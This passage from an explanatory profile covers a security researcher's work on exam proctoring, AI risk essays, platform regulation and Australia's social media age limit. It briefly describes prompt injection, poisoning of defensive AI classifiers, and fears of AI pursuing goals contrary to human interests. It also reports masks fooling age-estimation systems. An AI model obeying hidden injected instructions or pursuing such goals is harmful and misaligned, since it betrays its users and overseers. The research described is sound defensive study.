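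The finding about students' control of their own computers is likely to last longest, because it doesn't depend on any particular model. Hutchinson and colleagues found that some proctoring companies had replaced browser extensions with their own browsers, perhaps to gain more control. This may make cheating harder, but the browser still runs on the student's machine.

### How universities chose the software

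*It's been Lovely Watching you*, a 2025 study by Cohney and five co-authors, led by Elisa Shioji at Melbourne, examined how institutions make decisions about proctoring software. Reverse engineering can show that a school left encryption off, but not whether anyone there knew the option existed. Adam Aviv of George Washington University worked on both this study and Hutchinson's. According to Hutchinson and colleagues, the Shioji study found that universities often lacked the technical expertise or oversight to buy the software well. As a result, they got weak encryption, poor control over who could access data, and too little information about how long vendors kept it.

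If so, finding flaws and reporting them to vendors will solve only part of the problem. A university that cannot assess a product's security will struggle to demand better security or to notice that it has left a protection switched off.

Institutional records can also explain why a university abandons a product, including reasons that examining its code could not reveal. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Online Proctoring Needs Assessment*, which is not part of Cohney's research, explains why the university's technology office stopped providing Proctorio to the whole campus. Few people were using it, the licence had become too expensive, and it was harming students' experience of learning. The business school still kept Proctorio for 2024–25.

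Exam-takers seem to have become more accepting. Hutchinson and colleagues surveyed 127 people who had taken remotely proctored exams, repeating a study from 2020. They found that 77% thought the trade-off between privacy and exam integrity was sensible, up from 41%. Part of the increase may be due to differences between the two groups of participants. Most in 2020 were 18 to 24, while most in the later survey were over 25 and only about a fifth were students. The researchers found no difference between students and others, but with so few students they could easily have missed one.

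They attribute the shift to the convenience of remote exams and to growing resignation about privacy. To the extent that resignation explains the shift, the higher figure is weak evidence against Burgess and colleagues' objection that students could not meaningfully consent to software they had no practical way to refuse.

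## What has he said about AI risk and technology regulation?

Cohney's published views on catastrophic AI risk come from one short essay, which he and Simon Coghlan wrote in 2023 and later rewrote. In both versions, they ask readers to listen to people who fear a future catastrophe and to people who worry about the harm AI does now. They don't estimate the chance of a catastrophe or set out a detailed policy. Cohney has been much more specific about Australian regulation, especially of large online platforms and of children's access to social media.

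### One essay, two versions

In *AI apocalypse or overblown hype?*, Coghlan and Cohney (2023) divided people worried about AI into two camps. Pursuit published the essay on 14 June 2023. Italy had recently banned ChatGPT temporarily over privacy, and prominent researchers wanted a pause on models more advanced than GPT-4.

The later version, the University of Melbourne's *AI apocalypse or overblown hype?*, has no date. It mentions that the US government designated the AI company Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which places it in 2026. It probably predates Cohney's move to Tufts that August, because a byline gives his Melbourne job. That byline may be out of date, though, since the same page also has an older one with his previous title.

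| | June 2023 | 2026 rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the camp that fears catastrophe | "AI Alignment" | "AI Safety" |
| That camp's fears | AI weapons, lost jobs, systems that pursue goals contrary to human interests, superintelligence | AI weapons, a destructive self-aware AI, superintelligence |
| Concerns of the "AI Ethics" camp | Bias, misinformation, deepfakes, harm to animals and the environment | Exaggerated abilities, cost, deskilling, uncritical reliance on bad results |
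| AI progress | Fast, but earlier jumps gave way to long slowdowns | Faster than even experts expected, with the same warning about slowdowns |
| Conclusion | "Maybe" accept some lessons from each side | Take "the full suite of risks" seriously now |

Much of the essay reports other people's opinions. The rewrite includes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI will lead to human extinction within three decades. Unnamed critics claim that language models have few real uses, and the researcher Gary Marcus claims that they are reaching their limits.

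Coghlan and Cohney themselves say that AI can now do in minutes what would take a skilled professional a full day, and that giving such tools access to military and surveillance systems makes the catastrophic risks worse. In the rewrite they assert that AI has reached a turning point, a view they attributed to each camp in 2023. They describe themselves, "along with the world's experts", as "uncertain and divided". That may mean they disagree with each other, which is another reason not to infer a precise position of Cohney's from the text.

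The rewrite adds material on competition between the United States and China. It describes China as now ahead in AI research and American limits on chip sales as only a temporary setback. In its account, a change of administration also moved US policy from balancing regulation against innovation towards American supremacy in AI. It doesn't take a position on whether the chip limits were a mistake or what Australia should do.

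Coghlan and Cohney's military example is Anthropic, which tried to stop the US Department of War from using its technology for domestic mass surveillance. The supply chain designation followed, and Anthropic's rival OpenAI then let the department use its systems. Coghlan and Cohney see the episode as a sign of how hard it is for a company to depend on selling a product whose effects it fears.

The other new examples are from Australia. In Victoria, a King's Counsel, a junior barrister and their instructing solicitor were referred to professional bodies after their court submissions were found to contain AI "hallucinations", false statements that a model presents as fact, such as citations of cases that don't exist. Consultants and academics have also sent the government inaccurate submissions written with AI. These cases are good evidence that people fail to check what AI gives them, but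 weaker evidence of deskilling, since the lawyers may have known how to check.

The rewrite explains why anyone fears AI itself less well than the original. In 2023 Coghlan and Cohney explained that designers might accidentally build systems that relentlessly pursue goals contrary to human interests. The rewrite instead describes the fear of a "self-aware" AI, but a system does not need self-awareness to pursue a badly chosen goal.

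### The two camps and the AI winters

The division into two camps fits the argument better than the people involved in it. Some commentators in 2023 did want everyone to stop discussing extremely intelligent AI, and some accused the other side of playing up extinction for its own benefit. But the essay's own examples don't fit neatly into either camp. Hinton appears among those who fear catastrophe, yet two of the three dangers he lists in the rewrite are mass unemployment and the use of AI by criminals or propagandists. Anthropic represents the safety camp, yet its dispute with the Department of War concerned surveillance, a present-day civil liberties problem.

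The ethics camp has become just as mixed in the rewrite, covering people who object to AI's social effects and people who think the technology doesn't work very well. Thinking language models are unreliable may make someone more frightened of an army using them. Cohney's field doesn't fit either camp neatly, because a security flaw in an AI system is a present fault that becomes more dangerous as people give the system more power.

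Both versions point out that long "AI winters", when progress slowed considerably, came before and after earlier jumps in capability. This pattern has been a poor guide to what happened next, because language models kept improving through late 2026, including at scientific research and programming, the two abilities the rewrite singles out. Marcus's view that they are reaching their limits has not held up over that period either.

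Coghlan and Cohney never predicted an AI winter, however. In 2023 they wrote that some people suspected this time would be different. In the rewrite they say that, whether or not capabilities make another large jump, both camps raise issues worth pondering. That conclusion still holds, because a slowdown would not correct a false citation or switch off a surveillance system. But it doesn't help a reader decide how much attention each risk deserves, which depends heavily on the pace of progress.

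Coghlan has also addressed the question without Cohney, as one of five experts who gave separate answers in *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025). Three of the five said no. Coghlan's answer is not evidence of what Cohney thinks.

### How he came to write about AI

Cohney probably came to AI through security, though this is inferred from dates because his biographies don't explain it. He and Coghlan had already written about AI exam monitoring in 2021, and in 2022 he published the tests of face recognition in exam software. His contacts at CAIDE may also have contributed.

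In April 2023, he was one of eleven Melbourne academics who advised the government on cyber security. In *Submission in Response to the 2023-2030 Australian Cyber Security Strategy Discussion Paper*, Ahmad, Cohney and colleagues (2023) warned that attackers could use ready-made AI services to automate attacks and make them harder to detect. Attackers could also target defensive AI. For example, they could feed misleading examples to a program that learns to recognise malicious files, causing it to misclassify them, a technique called poisoning. The group wanted the government to fund research on these attacks early because existing threats already stretched Australia's security teams.

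They were also concerned about how security software affects the employees it monitors. An employer might record employees' activity to spot intruders, then use the same records to count rest breaks or sell conclusions about work habits. The group wanted legal protections designed with help from unions and privacy experts. They noted that about 20 years of inquiries into workplace surveillance had led to no substantial action.

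They opposed a strict ban on ransomware payments. They advised against paying thieves who threaten to leak data, because the victim can never verify that the thieves haven't already sold it. But when attackers lock a small company's systems, payment may be the only way to stay in business. A ban would push such companies to pay secretly, and the criminals could then blackmail them over the illegal payment. The group did not weigh the main argument for a ban, that it could reduce the criminals' income.

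The submission lists its contributors alphabetically and doesn't show who wrote which part, so it is weaker evidence of Cohney's own thinking than the texts he led.

Cohney has continued to pursue this interest through the students he supervises. He lists a 2023 master's project on using language models to translate programs into programming languages that prevent common memory errors. Since 2025 he has supervised a doctoral student who is studying how to mitigate prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read, such as a web page or an email, and the system may follow them instead of its user's. The project shows that he considers prompt injection worth studying, but none of the publications he highlights is about it.

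### Platforms, contracts and regulators

*Strengthening Australian Consumer Protection in the era of Digital Platforms* (Cohney, Harding and Dreyfus, 2023) gives the fullest account of Cohney's views on regulation. They sent it to the Australian Treasury on behalf of CAIDE in February 2023, with Cohney and Liam Harding marked as the primary authors. The Treasury was consulting on recommendations from the national regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC).

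The ACCC wanted platforms to act promptly when users report scams, harmful apps or fake reviews. Cohney and colleagues agreed, but they worried about false reports. Sending a report costs far less than disputing one, so a business could use automated complaints to knock a competitor offline. They proposed a procedure with a right of reply:

1. The platform receives a report, notifies the person who posted the material and removes it.
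2. That person can object, in which case the platform promptly restores the material.
3. If the person who reported it still disagrees, the platform decides whether to keep it up. The reporter can also ask an ombudsman to rule.

A platform that followed the rules would have a "safe harbour", or protection from liability for what its users post. The idea comes from US copyright law, but Cohney and colleagues wanted platforms to meet basic standards as well as respond to reports. Their reason was that copyright owners have a financial incentive to look for violations and report them, whereas a scam spreads its costs over many people, who may not bother to report it.

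The second step has a weakness, since scammers can object too. The authors chose to err on the side of keeping material up, which leaves difficult cases to the platforms' judgement. But they also cite evidence that platforms routinely fail to deal with scams that people report. The scheme would therefore depend heavily on the basic standards and on a real threat of liability, and they considered Australian law unclear on liability.

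In their most radical proposal, Cohney and his colleagues supported a reform like one proposed by David Hoffman, Cohney's co-author on the cryptocurrency study, which would make all written low-value consumer contracts unenforceable. Consumers don't read standard terms and couldn't negotiate them if they did. Australia had just strengthened its law against unfair terms, but Cohney and his colleagues doubted that the ACCC had the resources to police them. They also point out that terms influence consumers even when no court would enforce them. This weakens the case for their proposal, because companies could keep printing the terms and many customers would keep obeying them.

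The three authors were more moderate when they wrote for the public in Pursuit (2024) eleven months later. They suggested that platforms and regulators agree on standard privacy and security practices, so that clicking "I agree" would matter less. They also favoured enforceable rights like those in the European Union's data protection law. A flashlight app, for example, could not track a user's location just because its terms mentioned tracking.

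Cohney and colleagues recommended, among other things, that the ACCC hire computer and data scientists. They argued that the power to demand documents is of limited use because technology companies take care not to put incriminating things in writing. A regulator with technical staff could test a platform directly, for instance by measuring whether people would change search engines if their browser didn't choose Google for them. They modelled the proposal on a small research office at the FTC, where Cohney had worked. They also cited a draft bill from Senator Wyden, whom Cohney had advised, that would create a larger office.

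They also wanted a law to stop platforms from retaliating against outside researchers. In 2021 Facebook blocked the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying misleading advertisements. Such a law would benefit academics like Cohney and regulators, who often rely on outside research to find problems. Even with that protection, outside researchers can't see some facts, so the authors asked for large platforms to publish statistics twice a year on topics such as content moderation and political advertising.

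The University of Melbourne also lists a 2024 report by Cohney, *Addressing Big Tech Regulation in Australia*, which probably covers similar ground. The ACCC has since ended its inquiry with a tenth report. Its announcement, *Regulatory reform in digital platform markets is needed*, suggests that it thought the main reforms were still to be made.

### The social media age limit

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. Cohney criticised the idea while it was still a plan. According to the University of Melbourne's summary of an article titled "Banning kids from social media? There's a better way", he argued that the government overestimated the technology available to limit access and overlooked the benefits of social media. He also contributed to a submission to the Senate inquiry on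 the bill.

He then began testing the technology with colleagues at Melbourne and Princeton. Lavoipierre (2025) reported the early results for ABC News that October in *VPNs, 'Old Man' Masks, and AI*. The team tried three leading systems that estimate a person's age from their face, and fooled all three with cheap disguises such as a Guy Fawkes mask and a $22 "old man" mask. Most tricks didn't work reliably, but Cohney said about 20 minutes of repeated attempts was enough. He stressed the findings were preliminary.

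Iain Corby, who heads the age-check industry's global association, replied that some providers might stop 97% or 98% of attacks, and that researchers sometimes test demonstration systems with security controls switched off. Cohney said his team had used the interfaces the companies provided to demonstrate their technology.

Both men could be right about the numbers. If a system stops 97% of attacks and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has about a 46% chance of getting through. Real attempts aren't independent, because a mask that fails once will probably fail again, although a child could try a different mask. Limiting the number of attempts would help a good deal, and Corby blamed British platforms for allowing too many.

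Cohney's comments on AI in that interview were narrow and practical. He said that video game characters could still trick many of the age-check systems, and he expected AI-generated faces to improve rapidly over the next few years. Few 12-year-olds would write software to generate such faces, he said, but one person could write it and share it with everyone. He accepted that age checks would stop a reasonable share of attempts to get around them, but said the question was whether they would work well enough to justify the problems they bring.

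His current fellowship, a DECRA, pays for more of this work. According to the Australian Research Council's grant record, the project, *Safe & Sound*, is worth A$522,704 over three years from January 2026. He plans to test age checks in realistic conditions, including against young people who try to evade them, and to ask parents and young people what they want from such systems.

In the third part of the project, Cohney will explore whether encrypted messaging could detect known child sexual abuse material without weakening its security. As with exceptional access for investigators, the designers would need to show that nobody could subvert the system, because whoever controls the list of forbidden images could add other material to it.

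### The case for the limit, and its first months

Supporters of the limit have a good answer to the complaint that children will get around it. In UNSW's *Is Australia ready for a teen social media ban?* (2025), Michael Salter, an expert on child sexual exploitation, compares the limit to those on alcohol, cigarettes and driving. Teenagers break those limits too, but few people would abolish them. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, describes the law in *Swimming between the digital flags* as a delay, not a ban, and says it puts responsibility on the platforms.

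Bursztyn and Sunstein, who favour a different approach, set out an even better argument. A teenager who gives up social media alone misses the group chat where her friends make plans, so few will leave unless others do. A law can get everyone to leave at once. This answers Cohney's point about overlooked benefits, because much of the benefit to each child comes from the other children being there. But the argument works only if most of them leave. If most ignore the limit, the group chat continues and those who obey still miss it, whereas an alcohol limit may still protect the teenagers who obey it even if half do not.

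Most children under the age limit seem to have stayed on social media so far. *From Phreaking to Sneaking*, a 2026 paper by Nansen, Sandberg and colleagues including Cohney, cites the regulator's survey of parents, which found that around seven in ten children who had accounts on several major platforms still had access. The opinion column *A more nuanced way to tackle social media's harmful effects* cites an American study, released in late April, which found that about three quarters of Australians aged 14 and 15 were getting around the limit.

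Nansen and colleagues also held five focus groups with 15 children aged 12 to 16, between December 2025 and February 2026. The children widely considered the limit unfair and ineffective, and described learning how the checks worked and sharing ways past them. The researchers call this "sneaking", by analogy with the "phreaks" who learned to trick telephone networks into giving them free calls in the 1960s, and see it mostly as a practical way to keep an account, not a protest. Fifteen volunteers can't show how common these views and practices are, but their accounts help explain the survey figures.

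The figures support Cohney's doubts about enforcement, but they don't show that the technology is always at fault. The Biometric Update trade press article *In Australia, platforms skirt age laws* blames platforms for not applying the checks properly. Families also help children get around the checks. Swan and Gossling (2026), in *Australia banned under-16s from social media*, describe a 14-year-old who lost his Snapchat account and recovered it within seconds by asking his mother to scan her face, which an accurate age estimate would not necessarily have stopped.

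The figures also don't measure whether children are better or worse off, which matters more than the number of accounts. The burden falls on adults too, who may have to prove their age. People who gave evidence to a Senate inquiry often supported making the internet safer for children but were concerned about privacy and data handling, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Issues regarding the implementation of age assurance measures*.

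Other governments have gone ahead anyway. France banned social media for children under 15 in July 2026, and the United Kingdom plans to bar under-16s from 2027, according to Brookings' *Social media bans fail Black youth as a long-term solution*. Australia is seeking to raise its fines, according to *Hopping the fence*, a Competitive Enterprise Institute article by an opponent of such bans. Larger fines might persuade platforms to check ages more carefully and limit repeated attempts, but they would do little about parents who help their children pass the check.
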